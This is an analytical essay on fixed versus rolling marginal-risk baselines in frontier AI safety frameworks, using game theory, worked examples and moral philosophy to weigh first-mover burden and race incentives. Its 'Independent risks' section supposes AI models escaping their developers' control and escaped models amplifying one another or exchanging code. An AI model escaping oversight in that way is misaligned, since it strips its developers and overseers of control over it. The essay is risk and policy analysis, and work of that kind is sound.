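# Rolling risk baselines for AI developers: the burden on the first mover and the incentive to race

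## What a rolling baseline is and why it may treat developers unequally

Marginal risk, in AI safety, is the difference in expected harm between a world with a given AI model and a comparison world chosen by the assessor, called the baseline. Developers of the most advanced models estimate marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model and how strongly to safeguard it, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. The same model may look dangerous compared with the technology of 2023 but harmless compared with a model that a rival released last month. A rolling baseline is continually updated to include every available model, even those of rivals. Critics suspect that it gives developers a reason to rush and lets them use a rival's release to excuse their own.

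### Why developers measure marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model, or from all models together, without subtracting a baseline. Some older industries set limits on absolute risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Engineers can aim for such a number because they have statistics on component failures. No such statistics exist for pandemics started with the help of a chatbot. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the London nonprofit the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason marginal risk is easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, but a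 comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities.

One common way to make the comparison is a human-uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. For biological and cyber risks, the people without the model can usually search the internet, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If the people with the model do no better, the developer has some evidence that the model adds little, without guessing how many terrorists there are or how often they succeed.

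It also seems unfair to blame a language model for harm that people could have done without it. For example, a model can state accurate facts about a pathogen, but people can also find such facts on Wikipedia.

Subtracting a baseline works best for dangers that exist without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers that AI creates, such as an AI system acting against its makers. It adds that assessors should state the increase as an amount of harm and never as a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the modellers first estimate each step of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimate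 what the models add. They note that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system. The marginal risk of such a system, measured against a world without AI, is the same as its absolute risk.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Williams and colleagues list several baselines that an assessor of AI models might use: unaided human performance, the state of the world at some past date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Another is a world with no AI. Marginal risk means something different under each baseline, so a developer that reports "low marginal risk" without naming the baseline tells readers little.

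For the question of who bears the burden, what matters most is whether the baseline moves. A fixed baseline stays tied to a set date or state of technology, such as the best AI models of 2023. A rolling baseline absorbs each new model as it appears. (Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the two "pre-AI" and "post-AI".)

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are each developing a model that could guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. A finishes first and releases its model with weak safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering for misuse, limiting access and protecting the trained parameters from theft. B releases a similar model a few months later with equally weak safeguards. C could release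 at the same time as A but builds good filters first, so it releases last.

Under a fixed baseline of 2023, the order in which the models arrive doesn't matter. All three models can do something that the technology of 2023 could not, so all three developers face the same requirement for strong safeguards. Only C meets that requirement, if its filters work.

Under a rolling baseline, the verdict on a model depends on when it is released. A is the first mover, the first developer to release a model with the dangerous capability, so A is held responsible for the whole increase in risk. B and C are followers. They release their models when A's is already available, so theirs seem to add little risk. C's filters barely affect its result because the comparison leaves almost no added risk for them to remove. B and C therefore receive nearly the same favorable verdict, even though only C added filters.

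The claim that B's model adds little risk assumes that it is just a substitute for A's, and Williams and colleagues doubt that this is usually true. A would-be attacker may not know that A's model can help, may find B's easier to use, or may get further with both than with either alone. Harms from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use unsafe models, whichever company made them. So even if only added risk counts, a rolling baseline can understate how much a follower adds.

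### Where the idea came from

Engineers in transport and nuclear energy already used comparisons of this kind. In AI policy, the term "marginal risk" became common in large part through an argument about open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters, so the developer cannot undo a release. By early 2024 the US president had ordered the Commerce Department to report on the models' benefits and risks, and worried researchers were publishing studies of how criminals and terrorists might use them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) thought that most of these studies did not assess what risk open models add compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. They argued that this should be done before restricting open models.

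Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure. The analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defenses, gathers evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Six of seven earlier studies left the analysis incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues considered those six insufficient to show an added risk, though they did not call them wrong. In their own two trial runs, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers had long had tools for it and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, since open models let non-experts do quickly what used to take skill with Photoshop.

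This framework was a good way to calm the argument. But it let the analyst choose the baseline, with the status quo as the default, and the status quo changes. Once several companies have models with a worrying capability, the baseline includes the risk from those models. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework was not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it did not weigh benefits against risks, and that it could not make developers coordinate.

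*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published four months later, pointed out that nobody had settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems, or whose. It warned that if companies also counted the models they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argued in March 2025 that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. The growth is exponential if each release may add a fixed percentage to the previous total and linear if each may add a fixed amount, but it has no ceiling in either case.

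### Safety frameworks and the thresholds inside them

The choice of baseline matters in practice mainly through safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations that had one by October 2025. Anthropic promised in its original framework to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Regulation in California, New York and the European Union has since built on frameworks of this kind.

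Frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models above that threshold, the company plans measures including special access for trusted users and filters that block dangerous exchanges. Thresholds serve as a proxy for risk, but Ziosi and colleagues object that they capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the circumstances, such as who is trying to do harm and what other resources they have.

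A baseline can enter such a framework at two points. The first is the threshold, because "significantly help" can only be judged against some comparison. Anthropic specifies the comparison for a higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline is fixed, so a rival's release does not shift it. The second point comes after the developer has added its safeguards, when it must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Here a developer can consider what its rivals have released and conclude that stricter measures would achieve nothing.

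The clearest early account of the choice came from the developers' own industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) appeared in June of that year, when the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It contrasts "static historical standards", which a developer sets at one date and never adjusts, with "marginal risk assessments", which look at what a model adds to everything now available. (The labels can mislead: a comparison with 2023 is also a marginal one. The Forum uses the word only for the rolling kind.)

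A static standard is consistent and easy to check against. The Frontier Model Forum says it could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards. A static standard also ignores changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. The competitive argument has force, even though one would expect companies to stress it. Anthropic gave a version of it in 2026 as its reason for dropping an earlier promise to keep the absolute risk of its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace.

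The drawback of the rolling standard is what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models may each add too little risk to cross any threshold but together add a large amount. The Forum adds that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing risky models. It left the choice between the two standards open, but suggested that developers could match the strictness of the current ecosystem and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. That approach is itself a rolling standard, so it is only as strict as the ecosystem.

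### Three charges and a puzzle

The case against the rolling baseline comes down to three charges, and they need separate evidence.

One effect is that the rule rewards speed. A bears the burden only until it releases its model. That model then becomes part of the baseline, and A has to justify only the further step its next model takes. B also benefits from having a finished model ready when A releases. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, points to a related loophole: a developer can keep up the same pace and reduce the marginal risk of every release just by taking smaller steps.

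Another is that the rule penalizes cautious followers, those who came later because they were building safeguards. The rule formally treats C leniently, but C can complain that B skipped the expense, reached the market sooner and received the same verdict. C loses the reward for caution, which is less than a penalty unless the delay also lost it customers or money. Anthropic will be in C's position if a rival releases something comparable while Anthropic's own releases are paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

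The most serious criticism is that one release permits everyone else to take the same risk. Williams and colleagues argue that when developers measure themselves against competitors, the least responsible developer sets the baseline for the industry. Standards could then fall quickly, as companies rush to match a single defector, or slowly, through many small concessions that nobody adds up. An open-weight model stays in the baseline permanently because it remains available. *marginal risk is bs* compares the reasoning to that of a laboratory whose poor security carries a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

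A rolling baseline could slow the leader rather than encourage a race. If A answers for the whole increase in risk and those who follow answer for almost none of it, A would seem better off letting somebody else go first. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes such a gradient for open-weight models, with the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for those that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well behind. In the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, one commenter observed that most of the marginal risk comes with the first dangerous project, and a reply suggested that such a large risk would probably deter a developer from going first. But that deterrent comes from the danger itself, which threatens the developer along with everyone else, so it would exist under any baseline or none. The rule itself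 deters A only if a high marginal risk leads to consequences for A, such as a delay, a refused license or a bill for safeguards. Where A assesses its own model under its own voluntary framework, a high marginal risk on paper may matter little to A compared with several months alone in the market.

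## How much risk is charged to the first developer and to those who follow

The size of a developer's marginal risk depends on the order in which models arrive and, even more, on how their harms combine. A little notation helps. Let S be the set of models already available, and let v(S) be the expected harm from having exactly those models in the world, so that v is zero when there are none. A rolling baseline charges a newcomer i with

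v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

the expected harm with the newcomer's model minus the expected harm without it. ("Charge" means an entry in a risk assessment. Nobody has to pay anything.)

If A, B and C arrive in that order, their charges are v(A), then v(A, B) − v(A), then v(A, B, C) − v(A, B). These add up to v(A, B, C), the total, because the other terms cancel. Any other order gives the same sum, since the world ends up with the same three models. A rolling baseline therefore counts every unit of harm exactly once, and the order affects only which developer is charged for it.

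### When only the most capable model matters

Suppose that attackers always use the best model they can find, so that weaker models make no difference. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reasons roughly like this when it calls the added risk of an open model minimal if the model merely replicates what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. On their own, A's model would add 6 units of expected harm, B's 9 and C's 10. All three together add 10. Suppose also that no release may add more than 7. Leaving that limit aside for a moment, these are the charges for every possible order:

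| Order of arrival | A's charge | B's charge | C's charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

If the developers release in the order A, B, C, all three pass, and the total harm reaches 10 units under a rule that never allowed more than 7 at a time. If C goes first, it is charged 10 and fails, but it can resubmit the same model after A and B have released theirs and pass with a charge of 1.

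Under a fixed baseline, the charges are 6, 9 and 10 in every order. Only A passes, so the harm stays at 6. The three charges add up to 25, two and a half times the true total, so they would be a poor way to divide that total among the developers. They do work well as a test for permission with this kind of harm. The total equals the harm from the worst model, so it stays below 7 if every model does by itself.

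The first developer is charged the same amount of risk under a rolling baseline as under a fixed one, because there are no earlier models whose risk can be subtracted. A rolling baseline lowers the charge for the developers who follow, so the first developer is worse off only relative to them.

The discount also explains why C's filters lower its charge so little when C comes last. Suppose they cut the harm from its model from 10 units to 2. If C goes first, the filters lower its charge by 8 units, and C passes instead of failing. If C follows A and B, they lower its charge from 1 to 0, and C would have passed anyway. The filters cost the same in both cases. The smaller figure is accurate, because with A's and B's models already out, C's filters prevent only 1 unit of harm. A defender of the rolling baseline can fairly ask why C should spend a great deal to prevent so little, but B could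 have asked the same about part of its own risk, and these amounts add up to 10 units.

### Dividing the total fairly

If the order of arrival seems an arbitrary way to assign responsibility, it can be averaged over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing joint costs in cooperative game theory, shown in the last row of the table. The example has the same structure as the well-known airport problem, in which airlines with planes of different sizes share a runway. The largest plane determines the runway's length, and all the others can use it at no extra cost.

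A quicker way to get the averages is to split each block of units equally among the developers that use it. All three use the first 6 units, so each takes 2. B and C split the next 3, and C alone takes the last one, which gives totals of 2, 3.5 and 4.5 for A, B and C. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that this rule, already proposed for landing charges, gives exactly the Shapley value in problems of this type. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, surveyed the other candidates. The one that corresponds to the rolling baseline is the "priority rule", which charges each arrival for whatever extension of the runway it needs, so that those who arrive earlier pay more.

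The Shapley division is fairer than the priority rule in that developers with equal models get equal shares, but it is no better at limiting harm. Airport problems assume that the runway will serve everyone, so only the split of its cost is in dispute, whereas with AI models the main question is whether to accept the total risk at all. Shares of 2, 3.5 and 4.5 all pass a limit of 7, even though they add up to 10. Shares also shrink as more developers enter. If a fourth developer arrives with a copy of C's model, C's share falls from 4.5 to 3 while the total remains 10.

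Shapley shares also face a philosophical objection. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejected what he called the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each participant in a joint effort is responsible for a fraction of the result. He held that we should look at the difference an act makes compared with the alternatives. A Shapley share might be a sensible way to fund compensation after an accident, but it doesn't measure what a developer's release will change.

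### Independent risks

Followers are charged less because the models' harms overlap, but some risks hardly overlap. Suppose each of three models has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance by escaping its developer's control. A is charged 1%. B's model adds risk only in the 99% of cases where A's hasn't already caused the catastrophe, so B is charged 0.99%. C is charged about 0.98%, which brings the total to 2.97%. A fixed baseline would charge each developer 1%, which is almost the same.

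Williams and colleagues use the same figure to argue that a second model of this sort could double the probability of losing control. They add that several escaped models might raise the risk even more by amplifying one another's behavior or exchanging code. So a developer is wrong to claim that its model adds little risk because its rivals' models are just as likely to escape, and a correctly applied rolling baseline does not support that claim.

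However, neither baseline prevents this kind of risk from accumulating. If each release may add as much as 1%, a hundred releases that each add the full 1% can pass, and together they carry a 63% chance of catastrophe. Only a limit on total risk would prevent this, and it would be hard on latecomers. With a ceiling of 2%, A and B would use up nearly all of the permitted risk, and C would fail even if its safeguards had cut its risk to a tenth of A's or B's.

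Later developers get a larger discount when the individual risks are large. With three independent risks of 50%, the charges are 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The discount also grows when the risks are correlated. Developers use similar technology, and if the uncertainty is whether that technology is safe at all, either all three models fail or none does. If each model has a 1% risk, the charges are then 1%, 0 and 0. B's charge falls as its model becomes more similar to A's, even if the similarity includes A's faults.

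In an online debate about marginal risk, one critic argued that because there are only three to ten developers at the frontier, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, and that dividing the risk of human extinction by ten would hardly make it acceptable. A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first such system built determines whether everyone survives. The chance of extinction is then 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

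One developer alone would create a 72% risk, so the first, second and third developers to arrive are charged 72, 14.4 and 2.88 percentage points. The critic conceded that the simple division was too naive and that it is more accurate when the risks are small. Both agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility that developers could coordinate and the way an extra competitor may make the others less careful.

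The commenter was right about the arithmetic, but the third developer's 2.88 percentage points of extinction risk are small only in comparison with 86.4%. In a world of eight billion people, they amount to about 230 million expected deaths.

### Harms that grow with users, and models that work together

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model, so a newcomer's effect on the total depends on where its users come from. Suppose A's chatbot has 50 million users and causes 50 serious accidents a year, one for every million users. B launches an equally unsafe chatbot, takes 20 million users from A and attracts 10 million people who had not used a chatbot before. There are now 60 accidents a year. Under a rolling baseline, B is charged only with the 10 accidents added by the new users, though its chatbot is involved in 30.

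Suppose C launches instead of B and has the same effect on the number of users, but its safeguards make its chatbot ten times safer. A's remaining 30 million users have 30 accidents and C's 30 million have 3. The total falls from 50 to 33, so C's charge is minus 17. A fixed baseline would charge C with 3 accidents and give it no credit for the people it drew away from A. For harms of this kind, a rolling baseline can reward a cautious follower, provided that the follower wins customers from a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues put bad medical advice, help with suicide attempts and harm to users' mental health in this category. They think it may also include "structural risks", which come from how models reshape institutions and incentives.

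Two models can add more harm together than the sum of what each would add alone. One might be good at planning a cyberattack but refuse to write the code, while another writes the code but plans badly. Suppose each would add 2 units of harm alone and the pair adds 7. Under a rolling baseline, the first developer to release is charged 2 and the second is charged 5. If the limit is 4 per release, the second developer exceeds it, even though its model is no more harmful alone than the first. A fixed baseline would charge each developer 2 and leave out the 3 units that come from combining the models.

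A cost game is "concave" if a newcomer never adds more cost to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Thomson notes in his survey that airport problems are always concave. The claim that rolling baselines burden the first mover assumes that AI harms are concave too. This assumption is plausible for a weapon recipe that one good model can supply, but it is false for pairs of models with complementary skills, where a rolling baseline charges more risk to the follower.

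### When a follower really adds nothing

Developers seldom know v(S) well enough to do any of these sums. Before a company can lower its safeguards on the ground that a rival's model is just as dangerous, Williams and colleagues say, it has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that matching the weaker standard would not meaningfully raise the total risk. (Several companies' safety frameworks contain a provision of this sort.)

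Each of these is difficult. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. What a rival publishes about its model may be incomplete or exaggerated. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, and an outsider who tests the model may not notice them. An error in these assessments directly changes the charge. In the example with 6, 9 and 10 units, if B thinks A's model adds 8 units rather than 6, it will calculate its own charge as 1 instead of 3. Williams and colleagues expect companies to be biased in that direction, since competition gives them a reason to think poorly of their rivals' safeguards and well of their own.

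Even if the company gets all of that right and the two models are equally capable, dropping its safeguards will leave the risk of misuse unchanged only if three more conditions hold. Williams and colleagues are doubtful about all three.

The first condition is that bad actors know about the rival's risky model. They call this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may pick the best-known model. Another condition is that switching models is easy, which they also call questionable. They think it probably is easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard, since the user may need computing power and technical skill to run it. The last condition is that the two models have no complementary strengths, which they consider unlikely. The list is not meant to be complete, and the verdicts rest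 mostly on reasoning. Data on how criminals choose between models would be more convincing.

Even so, awareness alone can reverse the usual pattern, so that the follower adds more risk than the first mover. Suppose 40 out of 100 would-be attackers have heard of A's obscure model. B is a household name, and when it releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, 90 of them hear of it, including those 40. B has given a dangerous tool to 50 more people, compared with the 40 who got one from A.

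### Small steps and many developers

Developers can easily get around a limit on each release by taking smaller steps. If C arrives first with its model, which carries 10 units of risk, it fails the limit of 7. It can instead release a weaker version that carries 5, wait until that version is part of the baseline, and then release the full model. Both releases pass because each is charged 5. Under a fixed baseline, the full model would be charged 10 and fail.

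One could fix this by limiting how fast risk increases, for example to 7 units a year, however many releases a developer makes. The critic in the online debate raised this possibility but had not seen anybody propose it. The limit would work for a single developer, but if every developer had its own allowance, the allowances would add up. If ten companies each raised the total risk by 1% a month, the total would grow by about 10% a month and more than triple within a year, compared with 13% growth over the year for one company. The allowance would therefore have to cover the whole industry, and somebody would have to track how much of it each developer used.

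Nobody does that now. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't specify who decides when the risk has become unacceptable.

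Small steps are also harder to detect. A human-uplift study can miss a small difference, so a long series of releases might each show no measurable effect and still add up to a large one. Jonathan Glover's baked bean bandits are a standard example of this problem in moral philosophy (Pomona College, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021). A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, each of whom has a plate of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one plate, each has robbed someone of lunch. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each plate, no single bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still have nothing to eat. Glover's "principle of divisibility" counts an undetectable harm as a fraction of a detectable one, so each bandit in the second case has done a hundredth of the harm to a hundred people, which is equivalent to taking one person's whole lunch.

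Applied to AI models, the principle means that a developer should not record the added risk as zero just because a study finds no measurable increase. Parfit had a similar case, in which many torturers each turn a dial by an amount too small to feel. He concluded that we must judge what they do together. The philosopher Jeff McMahan is less sure, as the New Statesman reports. He asks whether a torturer who turns the dial all the way for one victim is doing nothing worse than one who turns it imperceptibly for a thousand. AI developers have a weaker case than most people who claim their contribution is negligible. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) uses examples like plastic bags and car journeys, which do harm because millions of people use them, whereas a dozen AI companies cannot each have so small a share.

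### Harms with several sufficient causes

Now suppose that A, B and C each have a model that carries 10 units of risk, and that, as before, one such model is as bad as three. The first to release is charged 10, and the other two are charged 0. Once all three models are out, even the first developer can say that its model makes no difference, because withdrawing it would leave the total at 10. The harm is still real, but no developer could now prevent it by acting alone.

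Philosophers call such harms overdetermined. Parfit's 1984 chapter describes five mistakes, one of which is the belief that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, examines the two cases on which the argument depends. In the first, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. In the second, X does something that will kill the victim, but Y shoots the victim dead a few minutes before it takes effect. If only the difference each act makes matters, neither shooter in the first case has done any harm, and Y in the second has only shortened the victim's life by a few minutes.

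Parfit's answer in 1984 was to look at the smallest group of acts such that the victim would have been unharmed if nobody had performed any of them. Belonging to that group can make an act wrong even if the act changes nothing by itself. The case of X and Y more closely matches a first mover that says a rival was about to release the same thing anyway. Petersson argues that people confuse making a difference with being a cause. Y makes almost no difference to whether the victim dies that evening, but Y's bullet is what kills the victim. On Petersson's reading, such an act can be wrong because of its own tendency to cause the harm, so nobody needs to be blamed merely for belonging to a group. This is close to judging a developer by what its model would do by itself, as a fixed baseline does.

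Not everyone accepts that this was a mistake. Petersson reports that Frank Jackson defended the reasoning Parfit had attacked, and Parfit himself changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from four years later, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He compared people in an overdetermined case to people standing in a flat valley, where no one can reach higher ground by moving alone. Each may be acting rightly, given what the others do, even though together they act wrongly.

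Parfit also held that people should decide by expected effects, because they rarely know all the facts, so his later view supports the rolling baseline less than it might seem to. If B is 90% sure that A's model already gives attackers everything they need, there is still a 10% chance that B's model will add the full 10 units. B's expected charge is then 1 unit, and if a unit stands for a thousand deaths, that is a thousand expected deaths. To claim that its model makes no difference, a developer would have to be nearly certain about what rivals' models can do and how criminals will behave.

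Judging acts as a group leaves the problem of how to judge each act. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed there was an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for single acts from the total effects of many. If three models together cause 10 units of harm, and any one of them would have caused the same harm by itself, a regulator could not tell from the total alone which developer should withdraw its model, or whether all three should.

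Courts have had to deal with this problem when several careless parties injure the same person. The usual test in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, so a court that applied the but-for test strictly would hold none of them liable. A rolling baseline would, more oddly, charge nothing to the first mine, since one exposure is not enough, the entire illness to the second, and nothing to the remaining three.

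Some jurisdictions drop the but-for test in such cases and hold every mine liable for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims where several models contribute to one person's injury, as with sexual images made without consent, though they do not offer a full legal analysis. The risk of liability may be greatest for a company that had good safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none. It could hardly argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable, since it had once guarded against it.

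## When the rule rewards being first and when it rewards waiting

Suppose a developer must spend more on safeguards the more risk its release adds. Whether a rolling baseline then encourages a race depends on how that cost compares with what the developer would earn by releasing first.

### A game with two developers

Two developers have equally capable models and must decide when to release them. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the first to release earns 10 and the second earns 4, because early customers tend to stay. Full safeguards cost 6. Under a fixed baseline, both developers must provide full safeguards, so the first nets 4 and the second loses 2. Under a rolling baseline, the first still pays 6, but the second pays only 1 because its model seems to add little risk, so the first nets 4 and the second nets 3.

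| Rule and first prize | First place | Second place | Advantage of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, 10 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Rolling baseline, 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed baseline, 8 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Rolling baseline, 8 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Under the rolling baseline, a developer does better by going second when it saves more on safeguards than it loses in sales. Here the follower saves 5 on safeguards. With the original first prize, it loses 6 in sales, so the baseline shrinks the reward for being first from 6 to 1. If the first prize falls to 8, the follower loses only 4 in sales, and each developer would rather go second.

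A developer facing a loss of 2 could instead stay out of the market and get nothing, which would cut the advantage of being first under a fixed baseline from 6 to 4. So part of the effect of a fixed baseline is to keep followers from releasing at all.

When both developers prefer second place, neither wants to release first, but neither earns anything until one does. Economists call this a war of attrition. In the standard solution, each developer gives way at random, just often enough that its rival gains nothing by waiting longer. With a first prize of 8, a developer that waits postpones a profit of 2 for the chance of a profit of 3. If the developers discount future money at 10% a year, each gives way at a rate of 20% a year, and the first release comes after two and a half years on average. If they discount it at 50%, the average wait is six months.

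However, the follower's bill may not be so low, because the baseline should include the first model as released, with its safeguards. If those safeguards work, the first model gives attackers little help, and an unprotected second model would add nearly the whole risk. A careful assessor would then require the follower to spend 6 as well, and the two places would be worth 4 and minus 2, just as under a fixed baseline. A discount makes sense if the first developer's safeguards leak, so a correctly applied rolling baseline gives its largest discounts after careless releases. It also makes sense if part of the 6 paid for inventing a filter that the follower can copy. But the follower could also get a discount by mistake, if the assessor compares only the models' capabilities and forgets the safeguards.

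### One developer skips the safeguards

If one developer releases first with no safeguards, as it can where the rules are voluntary or enforcement is slow, it keeps all 10 that it earns. Its unprotected model becomes part of the baseline, so the next developer needs to spend only 1 on safeguards. A follower that relaxes to this level makes 3, while a cautious follower that keeps full safeguards loses 2. A careless leader and a relaxed follower together spend 1 on safeguards, compared with the 12 they would have spent if both had met the fixed standard.

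Of the three objections to the rolling baseline, the claim that one release permits all the others requires the fewest assumptions. It assumes that one developer is careless, that later risk assessments count its model in the baseline, and that the models' harms overlap enough to make the next model look harmless. This can happen even if nobody approves of the careless release.

The claim that the rule penalizes cautious followers depends on further assumptions. A cautious follower gets minus 2 under either baseline, so the rolling baseline doesn't directly lower its payoff. It does fall 5 units behind a relaxed competitor in the same position, which matters if profits pay for the next model or if investors compare the two companies. The claim also assumes that customers will not pay for safety. If full safeguards brought in 5 more units of business, say from banks and hospitals, the cautious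 follower would make 3, the same as the relaxed one.

The game gives the least support to the claim that the rule rewards speed. Even with a careless leader, first place is worth 10 and second place 3 under a rolling baseline, a gap of 7. The gap is 12 under a fixed standard, because a follower that must meet it gets minus 2. However, the rolling baseline makes taking part more valuable. If two compliant developers are equally likely to come first, each can expect 3.5 under a rolling baseline. Under a fixed one, each can expect 1, or 2 if the loser can stay out. The higher expected value may attract more developers, and each will want a finished model ready for the day a rival releases. The rule would speed up the first release only if those extra entrants made the race worse, or if a developer could lower its own compliance costs without waiting for anyone else.

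### The least cautious developer sets the date

The more developers there are, the more likely one is to release too early, even if all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can act alone. Each member wants to act only if the action would be good for everyone, but each judges this with some error, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. If release is unsafe, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

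Under a rolling baseline, one developer's unsafe release can lead others to follow. If five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing an unsafe model and keep to their own judgment, the expected number of unsafe releases is 0.5. If all of them follow the first release, the expected number rises to about two, because there is a 41% chance that at least one developer releases and the other four then do the same. The extra models add no harm where only the most dangerous one matters, but they do add accidents and chances of escape.

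The 41% figure assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers use similar tests and read the same research, so they may well make the same errors, and if they always did, the figure would be only 10%. The assumption of good intentions, on the other hand, makes the figure too low, since a company that stands to earn 10 from a release is unlikely to judge its safety neutrally.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand stronger evidence when more people could act, or accept a group decision. With the numbers above, a majority of the five developers would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In a precedent from biology, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. A conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines for resuming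 it.

Lone dissenters have sometimes been right, as the paper concedes. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among people with the same security clearance. The choice of voters can also bias the result. People who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so a vote among frontier AI developers would leave out many of the people most worried about frontier AI. Even so, if only one of five developers that could release a model does so, the release mainly reflects the opinion of the most optimistic developer, which is a poor reason for the other four to lower their standards.

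### What the race models assume

Researchers have built formal models of AI races for more than a decade. The models below include no rule about baselines, but they help show what such a rule would change.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Teams also mind losing, and at the maximum level of "enmity", a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

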